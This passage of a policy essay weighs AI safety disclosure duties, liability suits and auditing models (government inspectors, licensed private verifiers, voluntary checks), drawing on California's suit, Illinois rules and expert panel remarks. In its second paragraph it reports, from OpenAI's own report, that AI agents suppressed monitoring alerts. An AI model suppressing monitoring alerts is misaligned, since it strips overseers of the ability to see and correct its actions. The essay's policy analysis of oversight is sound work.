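But *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), by Nelson and Pritchard, found the opposite effect. When describing their risks was voluntary, American companies that were more likely to be sued described more risks, used more readable language, and updated their descriptions more often. The law at the time protected companies that gave meaningful warnings about their forecasts, so companies apparently give more specific warnings when doing so protects them.

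California's suit gives developers a worrying incentive to publish less about their safety problems. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a company that never published such a report would have given him less to use. A duty to disclose reduces this problem because withholding the information also becomes an offence. Illinois will require large developers to report serious incidents and publish summaries of their risk assessments and results, in a machine-readable format meant to help outsiders verify claims about models. It won't require them to state a failure rate, the number of tests or the definition of a failure. Requiring those three items would probably do more for truthful claims than a larger fine, because developers could no longer comply with a vague summary.

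### Government inspectors, licensed auditors or voluntary checks?

Supporters of government inspection argue that companies can't be trusted to judge themselves. When the White House was considering a group to oversee testing before release, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the idea as an admission that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*). Unlike CAISI, inspectors with legal powers could demand records and would not need a developer's goodwill to be invited back.

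The government would also need people who understand the models. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center and wants strong federal rules, told the December panel that he doubted existing agencies had the expertise or coordination to oversee AI.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the idea of independent verifiers, proposes private auditors under public supervision. It argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so a statute shouldn't fix one method of testing. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could withdraw the licences of those whose work failed in practice. Fathom also admits a weakness in the FRONTIER Act and wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

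If developers choose and pay their verifiers, verifiers could also compete by being lenient. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said that his colleagues were trying to solve this problem without expanding government. The threat of losing a licence would discourage leniency only if the government noticed bad work. Catastrophes are too rare to reveal it, so supervisors would have to recheck a sample of audits.

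Defenders of voluntary checking say companies already have reason to be careful. Trump said of the accord's signatories, "they understand that they have to self-police", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Mark Zuckerberg said the companies' commitments to controls and audits should make people more confident that their technology will work as intended. Voluntary arrangements can also start much sooner than legal ones. METR began working inside Anthropic more than two years before Illinois will require its first audit, and it probably has broader access than a compliance audit would need.

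That argument supports starting voluntarily, but not relying on goodwill permanently. OpenAI gave its assessors less access than Altman had promised and faced no legal penalty for it. Licensed auditors under public supervision look like the best long-term choice for frontier developers, because the state can compel access without employing every expert. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the same panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure and what standard a company must meet. Illinois has left much of that standard to the developers, and its first audits are due in 2028.
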